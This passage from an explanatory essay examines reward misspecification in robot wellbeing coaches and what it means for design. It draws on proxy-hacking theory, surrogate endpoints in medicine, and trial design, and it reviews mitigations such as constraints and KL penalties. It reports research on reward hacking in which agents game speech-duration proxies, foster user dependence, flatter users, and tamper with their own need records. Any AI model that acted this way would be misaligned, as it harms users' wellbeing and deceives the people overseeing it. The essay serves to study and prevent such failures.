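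That final state may still be an improvement, so proving harm requires a separate theorem with stronger assumptions. The person must value every attribute, and for any given standard, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that standard. (Mathematically, the possible states that meet the standard must form a compact set.) If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, completely optimising the incomplete reward will eventually make the person worse off than the standard, however low it is. In the coaching example, reflection can't fall below zero minutes, so the loss is limited.

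Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system is rewarded only for the first two. It may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible total of 20. If no score can be negative, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. The designers would see utility rise before it fell below its starting point.

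Adding engagement quality to the reward does not prevent this, so designers can't count on a second signal to correct the first. In VITA, facial valence adds some information about mood, but the reward still leaves out time to think, contact with friends and whatever happens after the session.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related error that fits speech duration well. Talking may be a means to wellbeing, and a proxy that rewards the means even slightly can keep a system from pursuing the end. In the paper's example, reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but then keeps the system in an ordinary state for a long time. Staying in the intermediate state earns M/20 at every step. If M is 100 and each trip to the goal takes 100 steps, going there averages 1 point per step, while staying in the intermediate state averages 5.

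A coachee might talk for weeks about whether to call an estranged brother. Each session would earn the robot a reward for speech, while calling him could settle the matter and leave less to discuss. Shirali gives a similar example, in which a therapy chatbot prolongs conversations with validating replies, even if they delay meaningful progress. Neither example is evidence that existing coaches do this.

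Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant covers cases like the ten-minute session, where the relationship between a proxy and its target changes at extreme values. The change can be abrupt. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine faulty proxies in simulated tasks and looked for sudden shifts in behaviour as the learning system became more capable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues report in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine. A safe result with a weak learner may therefore be weak evidence that a stronger one with the same reward will be safe.

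### Influence on the user

In the examples so far, the user responds to the robot but doesn't change. A policy can also gain reward by changing the user so that they speak more. Suppose ordinary coaching produces 10 minutes of user speech per session. Another policy encourages the user to confide in the robot instead of friends. This produces only 6 minutes in the first session, because the user finds it odd, but 12 in every later session.

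| Sessions | Total speech with ordinary coaching | Total speech with encouraged reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 40 minutes | 42 minutes |

A robot that maximised speech over two sessions would coach normally, but over four it would encourage reliance. By then the coachee might sincerely prefer the robot's company, so asking for their approval would not reveal the problem.

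*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as influencing a person if their preferences, beliefs or emotions develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence, under this definition, if every policy that maximises the objective influences the person.

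They prove that this incentive appears whenever the system plans far enough ahead, but the proof relies on strict assumptions. It assumes that the person has only two possible states of mind, and that one of the system's actions is certain to move them permanently from the first to the second. It also assumes that the system is rewarded according to how the person evaluates each moment at the time. The average reward the system can sustain after the change must exceed the best average without it by a fixed margin, as 12 exceeds 10 in the example above. Real people change gradually and sometimes change back, so the theorem explains why an incentive can arise but not how strong it would be in practice.

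Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives and creates others. A system that optimizes only for the next step can't learn a scheme that takes four sessions to produce a reward, but it may choose clickbait because its objective leaves out the trust it will lose later. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods.

Basing the reward on what the person wanted at the start doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. They also compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either permits undesirable influence or can be so cautious that doing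 nothing is the only acceptable policy in many situations.

A coach's purpose is to influence people, so a coach that does nothing is of little use. A coachee who becomes more optimistic has changed as the designers intended. Whether an influence is good depends on how it affects the person.

Among the real cases, the best evidence of this mechanism concerns people who make content. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it did well, which gave the ranking more outrage to promote. This resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant, in which people deliberately game a measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* describes a bounty on rat tails in colonial Hanoi, where rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

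Evidence that systems change their users in this way is weaker. Lerman describes a feedback loop in which a recommender affects what people do and then learns from their behaviour, but a loop alone doesn't show that anyone's preferences have changed. Denton and colleagues review research suggesting that chatbot companions that never get angry or need anything may lower people's tolerance for the demands of human relationships. If so, these people may turn to the chatbot more, and it will collect more of whatever signal it learns from. But people can become attached to a robot that doesn't learn from a reward at all, as some did to Pepper, which followed a script.

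### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse and colleagues ask when improving a proxy could never make the target worse. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change in policy would raise one and lower the other. Suppose a robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two, so the proxy is hackable. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, no fixed choice of rooms scores higher than a larger one.

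That second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic every day earns 1 point and cleans one room. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on nine days out of ten, and nothing on the tenth, averages 0.9 points and 1.8 rooms, so the worse policy earns the higher reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, with every situation reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. If the robot can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, even within a narrow range, a proxy is always hackable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the target does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result still holds even if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible, or only those that rarely act at random.

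The position is better when the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, because every target then has at least one imperfect proxy that can't reverse the ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem holds only if the policies' sets of visit counts don't all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts are how often it is expected to take each action in each situation. Even the corrected theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, not that speech duration is one.

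A hackable proxy may never be hacked. Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition counts any reversal, even one that a learning system is very unlikely to find. Almost every practical reward fails their test, so designers can't use it to identify which rewards are dangerous.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the concern to robots that learn in simulation. Even if the reward is right, an inaccurate model of how people respond can reverse the ranking of two policies. This matters for projects like the memory game, whose designers compared rewards on simulated players. For models of this kind, even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe but imperfect model exists.

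*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less demanding definition. It starts from a base policy, the ordinary behaviour designers had in mind when they chose the reward. For VITA, the natural choice would be the human coach's behaviour. A proxy is correlated if it tends to rise and fall with the target while the system follows the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on such a proxy does worse on the target than the base policy.

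In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the goal is to shorten everyone's journey. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for this when cars drive normally. But the trained cars learned to block the slip road, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Total journey time, on the simulator's scale, was about 25 times as high as with the base policy.

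Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their environments, which also included insulin dosing and language model training. The proxy correlated with the target at first, but maximising it made the target worse than before. This is good evidence that an initial correlation does little to prevent reward hacking. It isn't evidence of how often proxies fail, because most of the environments were already known examples of reward hacking.

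They also prove a lower limit on the change in the target. If both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between proxy and target, then:

Target gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the base policy. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the system often does things that the base policy rarely did. The result assumes that r is positive and that the system only takes actions the base policy might also take in the same situation. Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy rises by 1. The target must then rise by at least 0.33 if D is 1, but it could fall by as much as 1 if D is 4.

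VITA's policy chose among the same three types of action as the human coach, which limits how far it could depart from the coach's behaviour. But nobody has measured how well the coach's speech rewards correlate with the benefit of each turn, so designers can't use the formula to calculate how much departure would be safe. Even if the correlation were known, it might reflect Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant, in which changing the proxy doesn't change the target. This would happen if people talk more because they are cheerful.

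### What is different about a robot

A robot coach usually has few users. VITA had 17 coachees, each with a separate policy that did not learn from other people's replies. If all 17 completed their sessions, the policies made about 544 decisions in total. That is too little experience for them to learn elaborate ways of prolonging speech. A strategy that changes the user over several sessions would be especially hard to learn, because each person goes through the programme only once.

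However, a robot with few samples is more likely to choose questions based on noise. If it has tried a question only three times, it can easily rate that question highly just because the coachee happened to be talkative that day. This is more likely to produce erratic coaching than skilled manipulation, but the coachee is still asked the wrong question.

This protection may not last. If a company pooled the experience of 10,000 robots, each making 32 decisions, its policy would learn from 320,000 decisions. And when a commercial language model writes a robot's words, the robot's speech also carries any habit of flattery the model has learned from millions of users, even if the robot's own policy has learned almost nothing.

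Physical presence could make a poor reward more harmful. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self protects people by deciding whether to open an app. A robot in the living room could start the conversation itself, and some people would find it harder to walk away from a robot than to close an app. The published cases don't test this, and people grew attached to Pepper over video calls, without the robot in the room.

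Personal adaptation makes harm harder to find. If each user has a separate policy, a trial with 17 people tests 17 policies, and an average improvement could hide a policy that has learned to keep a lonely person talking. VITA had too few actions to single people out as precisely as the chatbots of Williams and colleagues did, but a robot that chose its own topics and words could do so more precisely than VITA.

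The people most likely to need a wellbeing robot may also be the most exposed to its mistakes. Some users of a robot sold for home use would have depression or anxiety, and VITA's team excluded people with these conditions. If one of these users went over the same problem every week, a friend could change the subject or suggest getting help. VITA's policy couldn't detect the repetition because it had no access to the coachee's words.

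## Choosing and testing a better reward

Medical researchers also use proxies. Trials that measure how many patients die are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they call a surrogate endpoint. Doctors have drawn seriously wrong conclusions from some surrogates, and statisticians developed tests in response. These tests can also help designers decide whether a robot should maximise a particular reward.

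### The heart drugs that raised deaths

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack have almost four times the risk of dying from heart problems. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the irregular beats, and American regulators approved them for severe cases. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

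The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then randomly assigned heart attack survivors to a drug or a placebo. It included only people whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs were improving the surrogate. According to NEJM Journal Watch, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, and later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

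A surrogate that works for one treatment can mislead for another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. Yet in a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Researchers therefore have to test a surrogate for each kind of treatment.

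### What speech duration would have to satisfy

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists them as four conditions, which translate fairly directly to a robot's actions:

| Condition for a drug | Condition for a robot's action |
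|---|---|
| The drug improves the patient's health. | The action improves later wellbeing. |
| The drug improves the surrogate. | The action increases speech duration. |
| The surrogate and health are correlated. | People who speak for longer have better wellbeing. |
| After adjusting for the surrogate, the drug has no further effect on health. | Among people who spoke for equally long, the action makes no further difference to wellbeing. |

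The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose attentive listening and a question about a quarrel each lead the user to speak for 60 seconds, but the listening raises the user's mood by a point and the question lowers it by a point. Speech duration fails this condition because it is the same in both cases and can't account for the difference in mood.

A bad surrogate can appear to pass in a small study, because small studies often fail to detect a further effect that exists. The standard may also be too strict. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic. Designers could reasonably accept a proxy that accounts for most of the benefit, as long as no action available to the robot raises the proxy while doing harm.

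Maximising a proxy may be wrong even when the benefit depends only on that proxy. In the earlier example of a ten-minute session, the benefit depended only on the minutes of talk but peaked at five minutes. The robot's reward should have been the benefit predicted from the amount of talk.

### Randomising the robot's choices

In their causal re-analysis of VITA, Spitale and colleagues note that they could observe only what followed the robot's actions, not what would have followed other actions. A micro-randomised trial addresses this by choosing a system's actions at random, many times for each person. A coaching robot could choose each of its three actions with a one-in-three probability on every turn, and the coachee could tap a mood rating on a screen after replying. Because the actions would be random, a coachee's good mood that day could not explain why better ratings followed one of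 them.

With 60 people and 32 turns each, the robot would make 1,920 decisions, or about 640 for each action. If the ratings were independent, this would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two actions. The researchers could then check whether the actions that increase speech also improve mood.

Three actions provide only two independent comparisons, too few to establish a general relationship between speech and mood. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. It notes that researchers need at least as many long-run experiments as there are signals to combine. A robot's designers could get more comparisons by also randomising the length of its pauses, its topics and how personal its questions are.

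If cheerful, talkative people happen to get one action more often, that action will appear to raise both speech and mood. Sigerson and colleagues explain that this can create a strong relationship between two measures even when the treatments do nothing. One remedy is to split the data randomly and estimate effects on speech from one half and effects on mood from the other, so that the same chance imbalance can't affect both estimates.

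Randomising the action at each turn reveals immediate effects but very little about wellbeing months later, because over 32 turns nearly everyone gets a similar mix of actions. The share of summaries would average 33%, with a standard deviation of only 8 percentage points. To learn about later wellbeing, researchers would have to vary the mix between people, giving some coachees mostly summaries and others mostly requests for new episodes.

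### Forecasting later wellbeing

A surrogate index combines several short-term signals into a forecast of a later outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use two datasets. The first, from an experiment, records each person's treatment and short-term signals. The second has the same signals and the later outcome for other people, whose treatment need not be known. The researchers fit the forecast to the second dataset and use it to estimate the treatment's long-term effect in the first.

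In the simplest version, a treatment's forecast effect is the sum of its effects on each signal, each multiplied by that signal's weight in the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra point of mood after the last session predicts 6 more points on the WHO-5 three months later, and an extra minute of speech per session predicts 0.5 more. A new policy adds 2 minutes of speech per session but lowers mood by 0.4 points. Its forecast effect is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.4 points, so the index would reject this policy even though a reward for speech would favour it.

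The method requires a fair comparison between treatments, such as one made by random assignment. The treatment must affect the later outcome only through the signals, as in Prentice's last condition. The relationship between the signals and the outcome must also be the same in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job training programme for people on welfare. They had nine years of employment records, so they could compare forecasts with the programme's actual effect in Riverside, where it raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

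| Three-month periods of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index was close to the true effect. The average effect up to that point was nearly twice as large because the programme's early gains faded, as the benefits of a new robot might. But with only three months of data the index was far too low, and even at a year and a half the two datasets failed a statistical test of comparability.

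*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the method on nine long trials in development economics. The method underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, partly because the data lacked some relevant signals. An error of that size would matter more for emotional disclosure, where experiments found benefits of only 0.12 to 0.15, than for a treatment with large effects.

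For robots, testing a policy trained on a forecast is more relevant than testing the forecast itself. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of deciding which of a company's customers to target. A policy trained on one to six months of revenue did not perform detectably better than the company's existing practice. The index's estimates of the treatment's effect, however, closely matched those from 18 months of actual revenue. Sigerson and colleagues report that policies trained on the index and on the true outcome also gave similar results, but that this comparison had little statistical power.

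Forecasts fitted to ordinary records can be badly wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that might greatly increase engagement among loyal subscribers while slightly reducing it among people close to leaving. Average engagement would rise even though more people left. A coaching robot could produce the same pattern if talkative coachees talked more and quiet ones dropped out. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer to learn the weights from experiments when enough are available.

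They also found that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. Netflix was not measuring wellbeing, but the result suggests that designers should first try a short wellbeing questionnaire after two weeks, rather than start with an elaborate formula based on users' voices and faces.

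### Recalibrating the reward

An index can stop predicting the long-term outcome once a system learns from it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform where engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60. Sending everyone a notification every 7 days can raise the first number without raising the second. A robot could learn by itself to raise its index in a similar way, so its designers would need to keep comparing the forecast with actual wellbeing scores.

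The designers could ask coachees to complete the WHO-5 every two weeks and refit the weights after each batch of answers. If replies lengthen from 20 to 40 seconds and the forecast rises by 4 points, but the WHO-5 scores stay the same, the designers should reduce the weight on speech or drop it. The robot would also need to keep choosing some actions at random, perhaps one in ten, so that the designers could tell whether longer replies had failed to help or unhappy coachees had started talking more.

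The WHO-5 questionnaire becomes a proxy once it affects the reward. The designers should therefore also use a second questionnaire, such as Ryff's scales, and keep its scores out of the training data. If WHO-5 scores kept rising while scores on the second questionnaire fell, the designers would have reason to suspect reward hacking.

A score every two weeks still doesn't show which of the robot's actions helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the outcome of a conversation when it is only partway through. The robot's reward on each turn could then be the change in the forecast. Suppose the forecast WHO-5 score is 50 at the start, then 53, 51 and 56 after successive turns, and the actual score is 55. The rewards are 3, −2 and 5, then −1 when the actual score replaces the last forecast. They add up to 5, the difference between the actual score and the first forecast.

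Because the changes in the forecast add up in this way, the robot can't increase its total reward by lowering the forecast and raising it again, or by adding turns that leave the outcome the same. If the forecast is poor, the robot can still be rewarded for the wrong action along the way. The method also can't determine which outcome the robot should pursue.

### A study with three robots

VITA's workplace study had no control group, so a better study would compare three robots that differ only in how they choose their actions. All three would use the same body, language model, exercises and eight-turn sessions. The first would follow a fixed script of summaries, follow-up questions and requests for new episodes, the second a policy trained on speech duration, and the third a policy trained on forecasts of users' wellbeing three months later.

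The researchers would first need a pilot to train the two policies. They could divide 150 people into three groups and have the robot favour a different action in each, using it 60% of the time. This would produce 4,800 decisions, as well as wellbeing scores during the programme and three months afterwards. With 50 people per group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more from the later scores alone, so they would have to combine these with the earlier scores in a simple index.

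The researchers would train both policies on the same pilot data and then fix them. If each coachee had a separate policy with only 32 decisions to learn from, the three robots might behave almost identically, and the researchers would learn nothing about the rewards from finding no difference. Fixing the policies would also let them publish exactly what each robot had learned to do.

The main study needs more people to detect a smaller difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 16/d² people.

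| Difference between two groups | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 64 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 |
| 0.15 standard deviations | 700 |

With 64 people per group, the study would need 192 people to finish it. If a fifth dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit 240. If people's starting scores correlated at 0.6 with their later ones, adjusting for the starting scores would reduce the number needed to about 41 per group. But a difference of half a standard deviation is an optimistic target when all three robots deliver the same exercises, and a study of this size could easily miss a difference as small as the average benefit of disclosure.

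The main outcome should be the WHO-5 score three months after the last session. The questionnaire covers the previous two weeks, so a score taken during the programme would include the sessions themselves. A long follow-up can also detect effects that change direction over time. The platform experts thought such reversals were rare, but found them more common when a company changes the quality of its content. When Facebook removed ranking penalties for clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. A robot's questions are more like content than like the colour of a button, so their effects could also reverse.

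The researchers should also record how long coachees speak, how often they see friends, whether they miss the robot and why anyone quits. They should decide in advance that the main comparison is between the speech and wellbeing policies, and include dropouts in the follow-up. The results could take several forms:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The speech policy increases both speech and wellbeing, compared with the script. | Speech duration is a useful reward for these three actions. |
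| The speech policy increases speech but not wellbeing. | Any benefit of the extra speech is too small for the study to detect. |
| The speech policy doesn't increase speech. | The policy failed to learn, so the study hasn't tested the reward. |
| The wellbeing policy leads to higher wellbeing than the speech policy. | The forecast is a better reward than speech duration. |

The study couldn't show whether robotic coaching helps at all, because all the coachees would have a robot. Testing that would require a fourth group on a waiting list. The study also couldn't show whether either policy was safe for people with depression. CAST has a similar limit, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for extending the trial's results to heart patients unlike those it enrolled.

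### Other sources of reward

Asking coachees after each session whether it helped is easy, and their answers can provide information that audio recordings don't, just as the Twitter audit showed which political tweets people didn't want. However, people can misjudge what helped them. In Zech and Rimé's experiment, talking about an upsetting event felt helpful but aided recovery no more than trivial talk did.

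People may also give answers meant to please. Generous ratings led the mall robot's team to set a high threshold for success, and a coachee may be even less willing to disappoint a child-like robot that asks whether it has helped. A phone survey after the robot has gone should reduce the pressure to be kind, but it wouldn't stop a robot from earning approval through flattery, as ChatGPT did.

Survey fatigue is another problem because it can both shrink the sample and bias the average. Suppose a programme raises wellbeing by one point for 60 people and lowers it by one point for 40, for an average gain of 0.2. If 80% of the people it helped keep answering but only 30% of the others do, the average among those who answer is 0.6. A robot that learned from these answers would have no data on many of the people whose wellbeing fell.

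Asking people later gives them time to judge a session by what followed. A survey two days later could ask whether they would choose to have the conversation again. The expressive writing experiments support waiting, since their benefits appeared at later follow-ups, and YouTube's surveys about valued watch time use a similar idea. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, which developers would use to evaluate a system and, only after validating the follow-ups, to train it. They accept that the answers can be biased and sparse, and that collecting them can threaten privacy.

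Waiting to ask for a rating doesn't help if the person has come to rely on the robot and sincerely values every session. None of the robots described so far learned from ratings people gave days after a session, so the evidence for using reflective ratings as a reward comes mostly from other settings.

Coaches could notice problems that coachees don't report, such as growing dependence or repeated discussion of the same quarrel. Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the flattering ChatGPT update that didn't show up in its A/B test. Anderson and colleagues suggest that raters could look for specific features of a reply, such as whether it invites the person to consider another point of view or keeps emotional support separate from agreement. Researchers would still have to show that these features predict later wellbeing.

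Expert ratings also take a lot of time. Two coaches who listened to every ten-minute session in the three-robot study would need about 256 hours. Coaches might disagree, so a single rater, as used for VITA's rupture labels, isn't enough. They see the session but not the following week, so they may reward a robot for sounding like a good coach. If developers trained a model to imitate the ratings, the robot could learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

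Designers might instead add more signals to the reward, such as tone of voice, sleep or time spent with friends. The storytelling robot did well with a mixed reward, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results show that adding a signal doesn't protect whatever the reward still omits. Setting weights for more signals also takes more data, and 60 coachees provide only 60 later wellbeing scores. The platform experts preferred simple indices partly because people need to understand why a score has changed. Designers should add a signal only if it improves forecasts for coachees whose data they did not use to set the weights.

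## Limiting what a robot can do with an imperfect reward

Even a carefully tested reward will have faults, and some robots will reach customers with rewards that nobody has tested. Designers can therefore assume the reward is wrong somewhere and limit what the robot can do to maximise it.

### Limits on turns, actions and replies

The simplest limits don't change how the robot learns. VITA's eight-turn limit was one of these, but sessions could still get longer. If replies grow from 20 seconds to 60, the coachee's share of an eight-turn session grows from under three minutes to eight. The cap also doesn't affect how often people come back. Laban and colleagues suggest restricting the time people can spend with a wellbeing robot, presenting it as a coach rather than a friend, and planning how people will stop using it. A programme with a fixed last session would do some of this.

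A robot limited to a short list of actions can't learn to do anything else. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this restriction. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect reward does worse than one that ignores the reward, but some imperfect rewards are useful for a sufficiently limited agent. The theorem doesn't establish how short the list must be. In the invented eight-turn example, even three actions were too many because the robot could ask for a new episode every time.

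A scripted rule helps limit what a robot can do with an imperfect reward. If the robot must summarise at least once in any three consecutive turns, the highest-scoring session has six new episodes and two summaries. Compared with the highest-scoring session without the rule, its reward is 3.0 instead of 5.6 and its benefit is 2.8 instead of 1.6, although the reward formula hasn't changed. Scripted opening and closing lines, which VITA had, prevent a robot from learning to draw out a goodbye, but they don't restrict what a language model says in between.

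Designers can also reward replies whose length falls within a target range. Suppose a reply of 20 to 40 seconds earns 1 point, a shorter reply earns less, and a longer reply loses 1 point for every 40 seconds beyond the range. The table applies this rule to the earlier invented example of a robot that could go back over a quarrel at work.

| Action | Speech | Change in mood | Reward for the range |
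|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 20 seconds | 0 | 1 |
| Another story | 30 seconds | +0.5 | 1 |
| Follow-up question | 40 seconds | +1 | 1 |
| Going back over the quarrel | 90 seconds | −1 | −0.25 |

The range removes the robot's reason to bring up the quarrel, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer any of the other three actions. A question about the quarrel would also earn the full reward if the user spoke for only 35 seconds in response. Some people need to talk for more than 40 seconds, so a robot with this reward could learn to cut short someone who finally wants to talk about a bereavement.

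It matters whether the range applies to each reply or to the average. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that track several measures separately and keep their expected totals within an acceptable set. A coaching robot with an expected reply length of 30 seconds could be getting 5-second replies half the time and 55-second replies the other half.

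A bounded reward removes the incentive for extreme behaviour but not the incentive to cheat. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), simulated agents earned reward by relieving needs, so their total reward could not exceed the needs they started with. In two grid-world tasks, they learned to tamper with the record of their needs instead of relieving them. VITA had no action that could alter its measurements, and designers of later robots should keep this restriction.

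### A floor on a second measure

Constrained optimisation lets the robot maximise one measure as long as another stays above a floor. A coaching robot could maximise speech on condition that the coachee's mood, which they tap on a screen after each reply, doesn't fall. Engineers usually solve such problems with an adjustable weight λ:

adjusted reward = speech + λ × (change in mood − floor)

The program raises λ while mood is below the floor and lowers it while mood is above the floor. Designers therefore don't have to guess how much weight to give seconds of speech relative to mood, as they do with a fixed weighted sum.

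If the floor applies to the average, the result can be alarming. In the example above, with a floor of zero, the policy with the most speech asks follow-up questions half the time and goes back over the quarrel the other half. Speech averages 65 seconds, and the average change in mood is exactly zero, because each good question pays for a bad one. (λ settles at 25, where both actions have an adjusted reward of 65.)

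Setting a welfare threshold for each action avoids this. In their simulated recommender for everyday activities, Uğurel and Yabe remove every option whose expected welfare is below the threshold and rank the rest by engagement. A coaching robot with a threshold of zero would drop the quarrel and ask follow-up questions. Uğurel and Yabe show that an intermediate threshold works best in their model, because a low one removes nothing harmful and a high one also removes good options. The welfare estimates also have to be right for each person. If most people benefit from follow-up questions but one person finds them intrusive, a threshold applied to the group's average welfare won't protect that person.

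Another approach limits the proxy score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues for language models. Developers first train a model without the limit and compare the proxy with a better measure of quality, to find the score beyond which further gains no longer reflect better quality. They then train only up to that score. A team building a coaching robot would need wellbeing data to find that score, and would have to let a robot exceed it with a user, preferably a simulated one.

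Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints move the difficulty from choosing a reward to choosing constraints. That's true, but choosing constraints can be easier. A designer who can't say how much a minute of speech is worth may still be confident that no session should leave people feeling worse on average.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Regularisation charges the robot for departing from behaviour that its designers already accept, such as a human coach's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective for language models:

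expected reward − β × KL(new policy, trusted policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two policies choose and is zero when they match. The number β scales the penalty for departing, so a smaller β means a lighter penalty.

For a single choice, the solution is a simple formula. Let p0 be the trusted policy's probability of choosing an action, and R the action's reward. At the best mix, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so R − β × log(p/p0) must be the same for every action. The new probability p is therefore proportional to

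p0 × exp(R/β)

In the eight-turn example, a new episode earns 0.7, a follow-up question 0.3 and a summary −0.6. At β = 1, the exponentials of these values are 2.01, 1.35 and 0.55, which add up to 3.91. If the trusted policy chooses all three actions equally often, the robot summarises 0.55/3.91 = 14% of the time.

| β | New episode | Follow-up | Summary | Reward over eight turns | Benefit over eight turns |
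|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 37% | 34% | 29% | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 51% | 35% | 14% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 0.1% | 5.2 | 1.9 |

Because β is in an exponent, adjusting it can change the robot's behaviour abruptly. A new episode earns 1.3 more reward than a summary, which makes it e^1.3, or about 3.7, times as likely at β = 1. At β = 0.2 it is e^6.5, or about 665, times as likely.

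The benefit in the last column falls with every reduction in β, so the coachee would be best off if the robot didn't learn at all. The penalty slows the damage but doesn't make the reward useful. If the reward were roughly right, the same penalty would hold back an improvement.

The trusted policy matters as much as β. If it came from a human coach who summarised 50% of the time, asked follow-up questions 30% of the time and asked for new episodes 20% of the time, the robot would still summarise 25% of the time at β = 1. If the coach never asked provocative questions, their probability p0 would be zero and the robot would never ask one, whatever the reward. But if the coach is mediocre, a robot kept close to the coach's policy will be mediocre too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes this point, and adds that lowering β to escape the coach's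 limits lets the robot exploit the reward again.

Some designers may find it easier to cap the divergence than to choose a penalty for it. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) shows that the two are equivalent and that each cap has a single best policy. In the example, β = 1 corresponds to a cap of about 0.11.

### How well the penalties work

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind in their five simulated environments. The table shows scores on the true goal, where higher is better. The penalty on choices compares how the two policies act in a given situation. The penalty on situations also compares which situations they end up in, using a measure that grows much faster than KL when a policy does things the base policy hardly ever did.

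| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Penalty on choices | Penalty on situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as for choices |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

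Both penalties prevented the large losses in the second column of scores, but the penalty on choices gave almost no improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and insulin environments. The insulin policy's individual doses looked much like the base policy's, but giving slightly less each time took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

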